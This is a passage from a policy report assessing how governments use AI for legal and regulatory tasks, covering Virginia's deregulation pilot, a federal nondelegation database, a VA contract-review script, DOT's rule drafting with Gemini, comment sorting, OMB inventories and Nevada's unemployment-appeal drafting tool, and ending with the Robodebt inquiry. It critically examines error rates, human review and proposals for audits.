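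This was a better question than the one in HUD's "Statutorily Required" column. Bull explains in *AI-Empowered Regulatory Reform* that the pilot labelled each requirement as mandatory or discretionary, and that AI can separately flag requirements that may lack authority or contradict the statute, such as a $200 fee where the law allows only $100. Officials then know which rules they must change, which they may change and which only the legislature can change. Bull directed the state office and is enthusiastic about the project, but the method does distinguish authorised rules from forbidden ones.

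The difficulty was finding the right statutes. Each section of Virginia's code cites at least one, but the Virginia Office of Regulatory Management acknowledges in its *End of Administration Report* (2026) that the citations are often incomplete. They can omit provisions in the state budget, and they almost never include federal law. When citations are incomplete, the tool has to search all of Virginia and federal law, which the office describes as slow and "prone to producing false positives", though it gives no count of them. The office proposes that agencies complete their citations before the next review, which seems right. Incomplete citations would also affect HUD's tool, which relied on them too.

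The pilot went beyond legal questions, comparing Virginia's rules with those of other states and producing rough cost-benefit analyses. Bull says each analysis took about 20 seconds, or 15 to 20 minutes with a version that searched the web for studies. Where the tool found no source, it made an "educated guess" and disclosed that it had done so. Bull found it "very faithful" when told to admit to missing sources, but this is an experienced user's impression, and disclosing a guess doesn't make it accurate.

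The claimed results look less impressive once one separates the AI pilot from the three years of work before it. The starting figures below come from the Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Governor Glenn Youngkin Issues Executive Order 51* (2025), and the later ones from the regulatory office's final report.

| | At the launch, July 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory requirements "streamlined" | 26.8% | 35.7% |
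| Words cut from guidance documents | 47.9% | 49.7% |

The AI review can account for at most about nine percentage points of the cut in requirements, and probably less, because agencies were also making ordinary changes. It can account for less than two points of the cut in guidance documents. The office acknowledges that agencies cut guidance almost entirely by deleting whole documents. The tool had suggested shortening most documents by 10% to 50%, but many agencies said they had no time to do this.

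Virginia also uses the term "streamlined" loosely. The housing department had judged 98.5% of its 161,262 requirements critical to health, safety and welfare, so instead of cutting them, it estimated that its building-code changes saved $24,102 on a typical new house. That was 25.7% of the cost that regulation supposedly adds, and the state let the department count it as a 25.7% reduction in regulation. The department made this calculation in 2024, before the AI pilot. It accounts for about 40% of the requirements that Virginia reports as streamlined.

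Virginia also claims savings of $1.4 billion a year, but that figure covers the whole four-year programme. Cary Coglianese, who directs the Penn Program on Regulation, told VPM News that headline counts of pages or words easily exaggerate the effect of deregulation, because people may no longer read some of the text.

Agency staff were responsible for checking the findings. Reason reports that the governor's order required agencies to respond to a report based on the AI analysis, and Bull told VPM News that the agencies would decide on any cuts. The state has not said how many findings the agencies rejected or how many were wrong. Bull argued that reviewing AI output is far faster than producing the analysis from scratch, and expected the teams to become "much smaller". Planning for smaller teams is worrying if reviewers are as poor at sensing a model's errors as the caseworkers in Los Angeles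 were. Coglianese recommended testing several models and monitoring their performance, with closer scrutiny as the stakes rise.

Abigail Spanberger, who succeeded Glenn Youngkin as governor, ended the pilot by rescinding the order behind it, along with all guidance on the "AI Regulatory Reduction Pilot", from July 1, 2026. The Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Development and Review of State Agency Regulations* (2026) gives no reason, but it also ends the rest of Youngkin's regulatory programme, so the decision was probably not a judgment on the tool. Under the new order, the attorney general's office assesses an agency's legal authority for proposed rules and helps review existing ones every four years.

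### The Nondelegation Project

The Pacific Legal Foundation, which campaigns for tighter limits on agency power, has applied language models to the same question for federal rules. Its Nondelegation Project links each part of the Code of Federal Regulations to the statutes cited as authority for it. In *Navigating the Web of Agency Authority with AI*, McLaughlin and Scacchi describe two judgements the model makes about each link.

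It first decides whether the statute grants specific authority, which is an explicit direction for a precise task, or general authority, which is a broad grant of power. It then places the relationship between the regulation and the statute in one of four categories:

- directly mandated
- authorised but not mandated
- related, but not clearly mandated or authorised
- unrelated

These categories roughly match the distinction between required and authorised rules, but there is no category for rules that a statute forbids. People can read the model's explanation for each label.

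McLaughlin and Scacchi tested several models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and versions of Gemini, Claude and Grok. They chose Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was 94% accurate and inexpensive. They don't report separate accuracy figures for deciding whether a grant of power is broad or narrow and deciding whether it covers a particular regulation. The first task seems easier, so the 94% may not apply to the second. All these models are well behind those now on sale, and a newer one might do better.

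Even if the 94% accuracy held for both tasks, a 6% error rate across the database's more than 56,000 delegations would mean over 3,300 mistakes. These would matter most for the rare labels. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 regulations lack authority, and that a tool is right 94% of the time about both the lawful and the unlawful ones. It would correctly flag 19 of the 20, but it would also flag 59 of the 980 lawful regulations, so about three-quarters of its flags would be wrong.

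The database may contain errors that arise before the model makes any judgement. McLaughlin and Scacchi list section 42 of the tax code as the most cited specific delegation, with 11,110 citations, equivalent to a fifth of all the delegations in the database. That is hard to believe for a section that provides a tax credit for low-income housing. The software may be misreading some citations, perhaps mistaking title 42 of the US Code, which covers public health and welfare, for section 42. The project is still a beta release.

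McLaughlin and Scacchi suggest using the database to find regulations that may be unlawful because the statutory authority they cite is general or unrelated. An "unrelated" label is a good reason to look further, but it might mean only that the agency cited the wrong statute. A general grant is weaker grounds for suspicion, because about 37% of the delegations are general and the Supreme Court has not struck down a statute for delegating too much power since 1935.

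### A model that saw only the first pages

A much simpler input error occurred in 2025 at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), where a model was reviewing contracts rather than interpreting statutes or regulations. This report includes the case because the cause of the errors is unusually clear. The developer published the prompts, and the news organisation ProPublica analysed them with outside experts.

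Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer working for DOGE, wrote a program that used a language model to find contracts the VA could cancel, which the program labelled "munchable". The program gave the model only the first 10,000 characters (about 2,500 words) of each document. It used an older OpenAI model that the VA already had under contract, although other OpenAI models could take inputs more than 50 times as long.

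One contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The model entered "not found" for every detail it was supposed to extract, but still labelled the contract munchable on the assumption that it was for administrative support. The contract described the lifts as critical safety devices. The model also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth only thousands of dollars. The government already had the correct amounts in a public database.

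Lavingia admitted mistakes, which he blamed on a lack of time and proper tools, and stressed that other people would vet the list. He said VA staff later corrected the contract values. But ProPublica found that the clarifications added to the prompt after earlier mistakes all dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag. If developers correct only missed cancellations, each revision is likely to make the model wrongly flag more contracts.

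The same cut-off would be dangerous in legal work. An Act can easily exceed 2,500 words, with its definitions at the front and its exceptions or general powers near the end. If a program gave a model only the opening of the hypothetical Charter Boats Act, the model might correctly report that nothing in the text it received authorised a first-aid course. An official would see a confident answer with no sign that most of the Act was missing. Newer models can read far longer documents, but that doesn't help if the program cuts the text before the model receives it. An agency can easily test for this by putting the decisive clause at the end of a document.

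### Drafting transportation rules with Gemini

The Department of Transportation planned to use a model to draft regulations. In December 2025 it demonstrated its version of Google's Gemini to more than 100 employees. ProPublica, which reviewed records and interviewed six staff members, reports that the presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. The presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed in keywords, and Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking. One employee recalled that the document seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations.

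If so, the demonstration produced a justification for a rule but not the binding text, which in a transportation regulation might set a maximum pressure for a gas pipeline or an inspection interval for an aircraft. The presenter was reportedly not worried about hallucinations, on the grounds that staff would catch them, and dismissed most of the preamble, where an agency gives its reasons for a rule, as "word salad".

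At a meeting in January 2026, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said that staff should be able to produce a draft rule with Gemini within 20 minutes. The aim was to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. According to meeting notes, Zerzan also said that the department wanted rules that were "good enough" and didn't need them to be perfect or even very good.

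The 20 minutes and the 30 days are both targets, and the 20 minutes covers only generating the text. Checking it could take much longer, and the department has fewer people to do it, having lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, since Trump returned to office. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, argues that adequate checking might require about as much human judgement as an ordinary rulemaking, which would remove most of the promised saving.

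Academics who spoke to ProPublica thought that rule writers could save time by using a model as a closely supervised research assistant. Bridget Dooling, a law professor, said that it would make sense to experiment, with a lot of scepticism. A single demonstration and some remarks at a meeting don't establish how the department's rule writers use Gemini from day to day. Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted the department's claim to be leading a wider federal effort, and one called it "very much a marketing thing".

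One employee said the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which was unpublished at the time. This account is the best evidence that the department had begun to carry out the plan. ProPublica did not name the rule. Unless the department identifies it, people commenting on a new aviation rule cannot know whether a model wrote the first draft, and nobody can compare that draft with the final text. Ascher urges the public to ask for this disclosure in comments and in court.

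### Tools that sort public comments

A more established use of AI is sorting public comments on proposed rules. Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, reported in August that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using a generative tool to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposal. The Department of Transportation was using AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment.

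A comment's sentiment, or tone, can be a poor guide to the commenter's position. Someone who writes furiously about a recent train derailment may strongly support a new safety rule. HHS's *Using Generative AI for Stance Analysis of Public Comments* explains that the CDC tried sentiment analysis on comments about a 2023 quarantine regulation before it turned to stance analysis, which identifies the commenter's position. The CDC preferred a generative model because a classifier trained on comments about one rule might not work on the arguments about the next.

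That is a plausible advantage, but the published entry has no accuracy figure for any rule. The CDC entered "missing or not available" for documentation on the suitability of the data. Even a perfect count of supporters and opponents would leave out the significant points in the comments, which the agency most needs because it has to answer them. For example, if a supporter wrote that the cost estimate was wrong by a factor of ten, the count would record only the support.

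### What an AI inventory discloses

The CDC's description comes from its entry in the federal inventory of AI uses, which agencies must update every year. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counts about 3,600 uses in the 2025 edition. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the questions, and these are the most relevant parts of OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025):

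| Subject | What the form asks for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The problem, expected benefits and outputs | Whether the benefits appeared |
| Accuracy | The data used to train or evaluate the model | The error rate |
| Instructions | A link to the code, if it is open source | The prompts |
| Human review | Whether operators have training (deployed high-impact uses only) | How often they overrule the tool |
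| Rulemaking | Nothing specific | Which rules the tool helped to write or review |

OMB lets agencies report common uses of off-the-shelf AI collectively instead of giving each its own entry, and one such use is "generating first drafts of documents". An agency that drafts a proposed rule with Gemini could arguably report it this way, unless it considers the use high-impact. The public would then see a single entry covering both routine briefings and an aviation safety rule. Agencies can also withhold details that the law protects from disclosure, although OMB says that avoiding embarrassment is not a valid reason.

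The "high-impact" label triggers the main federal safeguards, which OMB set out in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), its memorandum M-25-21. The memorandum requires minimum practices for managing risk when AI could significantly affect the public. An agency must have a plan to suspend such a system if it performs badly, and must stop using it if the agency can't properly reduce the risks. The agency's chief AI officer can waive individual practices with a written justification.

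For high-impact uses in full deployment, the inventory form asks whether the agency has:

- tested the system before deployment and assessed its impact
- obtained an independent review
- set up continuing monitoring and a fail-safe
- trained the people who operate it
- given affected people a way to appeal
- consulted users and the public

Most of these questions are multiple choice, so an agency can report that it tested a tool without giving the result. Agencies don't have to answer them for pilots. They also decide which of their own uses are high-impact. The CDC classified its comment tool as neither "rights-impacting" nor "safety-impacting", the equivalent labels under the previous policy. If it took the same view today, none of the extra questions would apply. That may be reasonable for a tool that only sorts comments, but it would be much less reasonable if officials stopped reading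 the comments themselves.

These gaps are more serious for a tool that the Treasury Department reportedly has for identifying rules to rescind. To judge it, a reader would need to know whether it looks for rules that no statute authorises, rules that no statute requires or rules that are merely out of date, and how often lawyers agreed with its findings. A detailed answer about outputs could show which rules it looks for, but the form has no field for how often lawyers agreed. National Taxpayers Union's *Keeping Humans in the Loop* welcomes Treasury's inventory as a step towards openness, but asks for a visible history of edits and a clearer account of how the department decides that a use is high-impact.

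## Pilots in decisions on benefits

Nevada uses a language model to draft rulings on unemployment benefit appeals. A referee, the state employee who hears the appeal, must approve each draft before it takes effect. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* described the plan in September 2024 as the first of its kind in the country. A mistake could cost someone thousands of dollars while they have no wages.

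The plan grew out of the pandemic, when weekly claims in Nevada rose from about 20,000 to 200,000, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals*. Congress also created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, a new programme with its own rules, and many people across the country applied to the wrong programme or received the wrong amount. By 2023, Nevada's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation had more than 40,000 appeals waiting. The department began working with Google that September.

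### From the hearing to a signed ruling

Under the old process, a referee holds a hearing at which all sides give evidence, looks up the law and writes a decision within 30 days. The tool takes over most of the research and writing:

1. The referee holds the hearing by video call, and software transcribes it.
2. The system takes in the transcript and the documents in the case.
3. It searches a database of Nevada unemployment law and past appeals, and gives the model the passages it finds.
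4. The model drafts a ruling that approves, denies or modifies the claim.
5. The referee checks the draft and either signs it or revises it.

Nevada uses Vertex AI, a Google cloud service for adapting existing models, instead of training its own. In 2024, Google said it was too early to say which model the state would get.

The referees have an important advantage over the Los Angeles caseworkers, who had only a question and a chatbot's suggestion. Carl Stanfield, the department's head of IT, told Route Fifty that the referees "were there." A referee who listened to the claimant for two hours has a good chance of noticing if a draft misreports the testimony.

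Referees have less of an advantage on the law. Stanfield also said that referees "won't have to research law as intensively", because the tool can find provisions they have never seen. The referees then check that the provision fits the case. Reading the cited section is quick but won't reveal an exception in another section.

When a referee disagrees with a draft, the department investigates the discrepancy, according to Gizmodo. These investigations could produce a useful record of the tool's errors, but they could also discourage referees from disagreeing, especially if the focus seems to be on the referees rather than the tool.

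### A backlog that shrank before the tool arrived

Officials have often presented the tool as the answer to the backlog, but the dates don't support this:

| Date | Appeals waiting | Status of the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | More than 40,000 | Talks with Google begin |
| June 2024 | More than 10,000 | Contract awaiting approval |
| September 2024 | Fewer than 5,000 | Contract approved the month before |
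| May 2025 | "Pretty much caught up" | Officials describe it as in use |
| March 2026 | Backlog has subsided | Launch expected within weeks |

The June 2024 figure comes from The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*, which also reports that about 1,500 of those appeals dated from the pandemic. The March 2026 entry comes from the same outlet's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. If these figures are right, people working without the tool reduced the number of pending appeals by about 35,000.

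The descriptions from 2025 are hard to reconcile with a launch in 2026. Route Fifty wrote in the present tense about referees receiving the tool's recommendations. *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's entry for a state technology award, reported "transformational" early results, including quicker access to benefits. But the department was still testing the tool on old appeals in March 2026. Officials were probably describing test results as if they came from live cases, though limited use before the full launch is also possible.

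Now that the backlog is gone, the best reasons for keeping the tool are that it saves time on ordinary appeals and might help in the next crisis. Stanfield said that the state didn't want to be "caught flat footed again". But a crisis would also be a difficult test for the tool, because Congress might create another temporary programme, and the database would have no past appeals decided under the new programme's rules. Referees would then need to check the drafts more carefully, with less time to do it.

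### Tests on old appeals

The department tested the tool on old appeals to check whether it reached the right decision. The Nevada Independent reports that the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and did not gather information from all the documents. Christopher Sewell, the department's director, said that staff had fixed both problems.

The missed documents are more worrying than the wrong citations. Suppose a claimant quit because of a dangerous machine, and the file includes a safety inspector's report. If the system never reads the report, the draft may say that no evidence supports the claimant's account. Nothing in the draft would look wrong, so the referee would catch the error only by remembering the report or going back to the file.

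Sewell's statement is the only public evidence that the fixes worked. The department could make it much more convincing by publishing the number of test cases and the number of each kind of error before and after the fixes.

These problems delayed the launch by well over a year. Sewell said that teaching the tool to make accurate rulings was "taking a lot longer than we thought". The cost also rose. Gizmodo reported a $1 million contract, and Edelman's *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024) put it at about $1.38 million. By March 2026 the total price was $2.6 million, of which the state had spent about $1.1 million. The department deserves credit for continuing to test the tool instead of launching it on schedule, and for dropping a separate AI invoice project that did not deliver the promised benefits.

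The contract requires 90% of the tool's decisions to be correct, as judged by state workers. The state wants the actual rate to be a bit higher, but it has not said publicly what it was when the tool went into use.

### What a 90% success rate would mean

At exactly 90%, 1,000 appeals would produce 100 wrong drafts. The number of wrong rulings then depends on how many of those drafts the referees catch. Nobody has measured this, so the rates in this table are assumptions:

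| Wrong drafts caught | Wrong rulings per 1,000 appeals |
|---|---|
| 20% | 80 |
| 50% | 50 |
| 90% | 10 |

The first row is close to how the Los Angeles caseworkers performed when the chatbot was wrong. Referees should do better, because they attended the hearing and can look up the law. But they can also introduce errors. Wrongly changing 2% of the 900 correct drafts would add 18 wrong rulings.

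Whether 50 wrong rulings would be an improvement depends on how many mistakes referees make without the tool. The tool helps if they get 80 in 1,000 wrong, but does harm if they get only 20 wrong. Amy Perez, who worked on modernising unemployment systems for Colorado and the US Department of Labor, told Gizmodo that agencies should deploy such a tool only after establishing that it is "as good as or better than a human". Agencies can't establish this from the 90% target without a comparable figure for the referees.

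Few wrong rulings would reach a court. During the pandemic, The Nevada Independent reported that the department expected about 2% of 16,000 pandemic-aid appeals to lead to petitions for judicial review. At that r, only about one of the 50 wrong rulings would reach a court. The real number might be higher, since people with a wrong ruling have more reason to petition, but many of them can't afford to wait or don't know that the ruling is wrong.

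Elizabeth Carmona, a senior attorney at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a district court can't substitute its own judgement for the referee's on questions of fact. If the model invents a fact and the referee signs the ruling, the court may have to accept that fact on appeal. The referee's check is therefore the last real chance to correct many factual errors.

### Why agreement with staff is a weak measure

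A 90% success rate, as the contract defines it, measures how often staff accept the tool's decisions, which can differ from how often the decisions are legally correct. Staff may accept a wrong draft because it is persuasive or because they would have made the same mistake. If the office has misapplied a provision for years, a tool that retrieves its past appeals will probably misapply the provision too, and staff will mark the result as correct.

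Testing on old appeals has another weakness. The database contains past appeals, so if a test case was among them, the system could have found the original ruling and copied its outcome. The testers could easily have prevented this by removing the test cases from the database, but the public accounts of the tests don't show whether they did.

A single success rate also hides who bears the errors. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 appellants should receive benefits and 700 should not, and that the tool makes these mistakes:

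| Correct result | Appeals | Tool gets wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant benefits | 300 | 90 | 30% |
| Deny benefits | 700 | 10 | 1.4% |
| All appeals | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

The tool meets the 90% target, yet it would refuse benefits to three in ten of the people entitled to them. A wrongful grant costs the state money and may leave the claimant with a debt if the state later asks for the money back. An agency can't tell which problem it has unless it counts the two kinds of error separately.

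A better audit would start with a random sample of recent appeals that are not in the tool's database. Two experienced referees or lawyers would each decide every appeal without seeing the tool's draft or the other's answer, and a third would settle any disagreement. Their rate of disagreement would also show how much of the tool's apparent error is ordinary uncertainty about hard cases.

The auditors would then give each draft separate scores for law and facts. The legal score would reflect whether the draft used the right provision and every relevant exception, and the factual score whether it took account of every document and reported the testimony accurately. A draft can reach the right outcome through faulty reasoning that may produce a wrong outcome in another case. Separate scores also make errors easier to fix, because missed documents and misread statutes have different causes.

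The audit should cover the signed rulings as well as the drafts. The most informative approach would be to choose at random which referees see a draft, as researchers in Dane County did with judges and bail recommendations, and have auditors grade the rulings without knowing which ones involved the tool. This would show whether referees make more or fewer mistakes with the tool than without it.

Such an audit would be expensive, and a small one would give only a rough answer. If auditors found 10 wrong rulings in a sample of 200, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 9%. That would still be far more informative than the current figures. The department would also have to repeat the audit when Google changed the underlying model, because the old result might no longer apply.

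The department has a governance committee to monitor hallucinations and bias. In 2024 Stanfield said the committee would meet weekly while staff were adapting the model, and quarterly once the system was live. Quarterly meetings could leave a new error in place for three months, although the investigations of referees' disagreements may reveal some problems sooner.

The tool might also reinforce its own errors. According to the department's award entry, referees' decisions and feedback help to refine the AI. This is useful when a referee corrects a mistake, but if a referee signs a wrong draft and the ruling goes into the database, the tool could later retrieve it as support for the same mistake. An agency could reduce this risk by adding only independently checked rulings to the database.

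### Which appeals would get faster

Officials have given several estimates of the time the tool saves, and their allowance for human review has grown:

| Date | Referee working alone | Tool's draft | Referee's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 3 hours on average | Up to 5 minutes | Not given |
| May 2025 | 15 minutes to a day | 2 minutes | 3–5 minutes |
| March 2026 | 10 minutes to several hours | 5 minutes | 10–30 minutes |

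A review of three to five minutes would be alarming for a hearing that lasted up to five hours. The estimate of 10 to 30 minutes is more believable, and it means that an appeal takes 15 to 35 minutes in total once the hearing is over. Whether this is faster depends on how long the referee would have needed alone:

| Referee working alone | With a 10-minute review | With a 30-minute review |
|---|---|---|
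| 10 minutes | 5 minutes slower | 25 minutes slower |
| 20 minutes | 5 minutes faster | 15 minutes slower |
| 1 hour | 45 minutes faster | 25 minutes faster |
| 3 hours | 2 hours 45 minutes faster | 2 hours 25 minutes faster |

The tool slows down any appeal that a referee could write up in under 15 minutes and speeds up any that would take more than 35. In between, the result depends on how long the review takes. Counting only the referee's own time, the limits are 10 and 30 minutes, because the referee can do something else while the tool is drafting. The department could therefore leave the simplest appeals to referees and lose almost nothing.

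The time saved on long appeals could be large. If the three-hour average is right, referees would spend 3,000 hours writing decisions on 1,000 of these appeals themselves, but at most 500 hours reviewing drafts. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services told Gizmodo that the time savings happen only "if the review is very cursory". That seems too strong, because a long decision takes time to write even when the referee already knows the answer, and a model can draft it quickly.

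Shah's objection is more persuasive for the hardest appeals. Cases with several witnesses and a long transcript offer the largest saving in theory, but they also give the model the most chances to miss something. A referee can't reread the transcript of a five-hour hearing in thirty minutes, so they would have to rely on memory and notes or take much longer than the department estimates.

In its award entry, the department claims that the tool cuts turnaround time by "up to 75%". Going from three hours to five minutes would be a 97% cut, so the department's figure may include some time for review. "Up to" describes the best case, and the entry doesn't give an average. The tool doesn't shorten hearings, so if the department is short of people to hold them, claimants will wait less only if referees use the time they save to hold more.

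### The department's case and the objections

The department's argument for speed is understandable. People waiting for an appeal may be unable to pay their rent, and a correct decision is of limited use if they have already been evicted. During the pandemic, some people waited for months.

Its other main argument is consistency. Two referees can read the same provision differently and reach different results for similar claimants, and a common first draft should reduce this. The award entry reports that consistency and equity have "significantly improved", but gives no measurement. An agency could measure consistency by giving the same files to several referees, some with the tool and some without, and comparing how much the decisions vary within each group. It would still need to test accuracy separately.

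The entry also says that the department consistently beat timeliness standards set by the "Department of Justice", probably a mistake for the Department of Labor, which oversees state unemployment systems. Beating these standards is evidence of speed, not accuracy. Because the entry predates the 2026 launch, much of the improvement may be due to the shrinking backlog.

Some objections concern the people whose appeals go through the system. Their consent isn't required, and state senator Dina Neal told The Nevada Independent that Nevada was contracting away citizens' rights "without their knowledge". In *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in the same publication, human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll adds that claimants can't opt out and that it is unclear whether anyone will tell them about the tool.

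Notifying claimants that a model is used seems more important than getting their consent. Agencies don't normally ask permission to use software, and claimants who opted out might have to wait longer. But claimants who know that a model drafted the ruling have a reason to check the cited law and look for missing documents. The department could tell them in one sentence of the letter. Whether the law requires notice is a separate question about due process.

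Matthew Dahl, a Yale researcher who has studied legal AI tools, told Gizmodo that it may be difficult to work out where an error came from when a model writes a recommendation and a person edits it. Errors are hard to trace within the model itself, but the department could save the passages the system retrieved, the original draft and the referee's changes for every case. These records would show whether the search missed a provision, the model misread it or the referee introduced the mistake, which is most of what a claimant's lawyer would need.

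Driscoll's strongest point is that a referee who keeps rejecting drafts looks like "the bottleneck", because the department has spent heavily on the tool and its director has championed it. Michele Evermore, a former Department of Labor official, had a similar worry about referees who are under pressure to clear a backlog and only have to tick a box. That pressure should be lower now that the backlog has gone, but it would return quickly if the department cut the number of referees because of the expected savings.

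Appeal files also raise privacy concerns because they can contain tax records, Social Security numbers and health details. The department says Google can't see personally identifiable information or use the data for other purposes. The data stays in the continental United States, and the state controls the encryption keys. Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, reviewed the contract and security documents and thought the platform itself was secure. Son was more concerned about hallucinations, bias and reviewers who trust the tool too much.

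### Since the launch

*Lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (Lyle, 2026) reports that the department was using the tool in appeals by September 2026. The department does not appear to have published an error rate, the number of drafts that referees have changed, or the results of its investigations into disagreements. There is no sign so far of a court challenge to a ruling the tool drafted, but this is weak evidence that the rulings are sound, because claimants who don't know about the tool can't challenge its use.

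Neal told Lyle that nobody had reviewed cases in which the system failed or automation bias may have affected a decision. Edgar Flores, who chairs the legislature's interim committee on government affairs, said lawmakers had heard of people who were denied benefits and could not reach a human during their appeal. His account conflicts with the department's, in which a referee hears every case. Flores may have been describing trouble with phone lines or another automated service, but the report doesn't give enough detail to tell.

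In August 2026 the committee approved a proposal for a bill that would require transparency about AI in state and local government and guard against bias in automated decisions. The legislature will take it up in the session that begins in February 2027. Neal expects agencies to report no problems and wants an audit to check.

### Tools that answer questions about benefits

Other tools in Nevada's benefits system have a more limited role. The Silver State Health Insurance Exchange, which runs the state's online insurance marketplace, introduced an AI phone agent in November 2023. The Nevada Independent reports that the AI agent answers basic questions, such as how to contact an insurance agent, and leaves complex questions about eligibility to staff.

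The phone agent handled 15% of calls during the enrolment period. In its first four months, average waiting times were 20% lower than a year earlier. Conversations were 30% longer, which the exchange's director attributed to staff taking fewer simple calls. A quality team reviews the agent's conversations and can report problems to the supplier. The exchange has also piloted a chatbot that answers employees' questions about procedure, much like the one for caseworkers in Los Angeles.

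These tools don't recommend whether a particular person should receive benefits, so their mistakes are usually less serious and easier to correct. But a wrong answer about eligibility could persuade somebody not to apply. That person would have no refusal to appeal, and the agency would have no record of a wrong decision. It is therefore sensible to leave eligibility questions to staff, provided the phone agent can recognise when a caller is asking one indirectly.

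Tools that summarise files are harder to classify. A summary contains no recommendation, but if it omits the safety inspector's report, the referee may reach the same wrong decision as if the model had recommended it. Nevada's tool produces both. The department could adopt one of the improvements Green discusses and release the draft only after referees have recorded a provisional decision, based on the relevant provisions and links to the evidence. Referees would still save much of the time they spend writing, and each disagreement with the draft would be far better evidence of the tool's accuracy than a final signature.

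## What inquiries found when earlier automated systems got the law wrong

Investigators have examined the legal errors of two older systems, Australia's Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS, more thoroughly than any inquiry has yet examined a language model's. Both systems applied fixed rules that programmers had written, rather than using a language model, and officials used both to demand money from people who had claimed benefits. The main error in both was that officials spread a person's earnings evenly over a long period and treated the average as what the person had earned each week or fortnight.

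### How Robodebt turned uneven earnings into debts

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme popularly known as Robodebt. It checked the incomes of people whose benefits depended on what they earned each fortnight. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the system divided a person's income from tax office records evenly across a period and compared the result with the person's own fortnightly reports. The department issued debts to people who didn't explain the difference.

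Suppose someone claims an unemployment benefit from July to December while looking for work, and truthfully reports earning nothing. In January they start a job paying $2,000 a fortnight and stop claiming. In this simplified example, the benefit is $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200.

| | July–December | January–June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | $0 | $2,000 |
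| Averaged earnings per fortnight | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | $600 | None |
| Benefit due on the averaged figure | $200 | Not applicable |

The year's $26,000, averaged over 26 fortnights, comes to $1,000 a fortnight. Using that average, the department calculates that it overpaid the person by $400 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit, and it claims $5,200, although the person owes nothing.

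Averaging works if someone earns the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later inquiry, pointed out on the policy blog Austaxpolicy that many people on benefits don't, particularly students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

The scheme's use of averaging was legally flawed for the same reason. The statute based entitlement on actual fortnightly income, and an annual total doesn't show what anyone earned in a given fortnight. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) adds that the scheme reversed the burden of proof, since people had to disprove a debt for which the department had no real evidence. Averaging wasn't always unlawful. The department had occasionally used it before the scheme, usually with the person's agreement and with other evidence that their income was regular.

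The Federal Court puts the unlawful debts at $1.763 billion at least, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. Carney gives higher counts (794,000 debts and 526,000 people) but a similar amount of money. The two counts may cover different categories of debt.

### What the lawyers had said

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. Its findings about legal advice are the most useful part for understanding how an agency misreads a statute, and the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) sets them out in detail.

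In June 2014, officials at Human Services wrote that legislation was "not a barrier" because section 1068-G8 of the Social Security Act allowed them to average income. The commission called this a "complete misunderstanding". The section authorises a form of averaging, but only in circumstances it lists. STARA made the same kind of mistake with Michigan's food stamp provision.

The officials who wrote this were not lawyers. Later that year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, correctly advised that a debt based on averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. Human Services also had its own test results from 2014, in which just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the manually calculated amount. That figure includes differences of any size, but it should have stopped the project.

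A February 2015 briefing told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. Officials instead removed the references to averaging from the proposal, and the version that went to Cabinet weeks later included an assurance that the way the department assessed income would not change. The commission found that one senior official had set out to mislead Cabinet, and that the responsible minister had failed to ask why the need for legislation had disappeared.

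The warnings continued after the launch:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | A tribunal member rules that averaging is unlawful | The department neither appeals nor stops |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice finds averaging impermissible | Nobody finalises it or acts on it |
| March 2019 | A government solicitor advises on a debt that Madeleine Masterton has challenged in court | The department drops the debt, and the scheme continues for months |

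The tribunal member was Terry Carney, the law professor who wrote the article quoted above, so he is not a neutral commentator, though the courts and the commission later agreed with him. The details of his ruling and the 2018 advice come from The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) reported the Masterton case. The department avoided a court ruling on averaging by dropping that debt. The scheme ended in November 2019, the same month a Federal Court order in another case, *Amato*, described a debt decision of this kind as irrational.

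### Compensation and proposed laws

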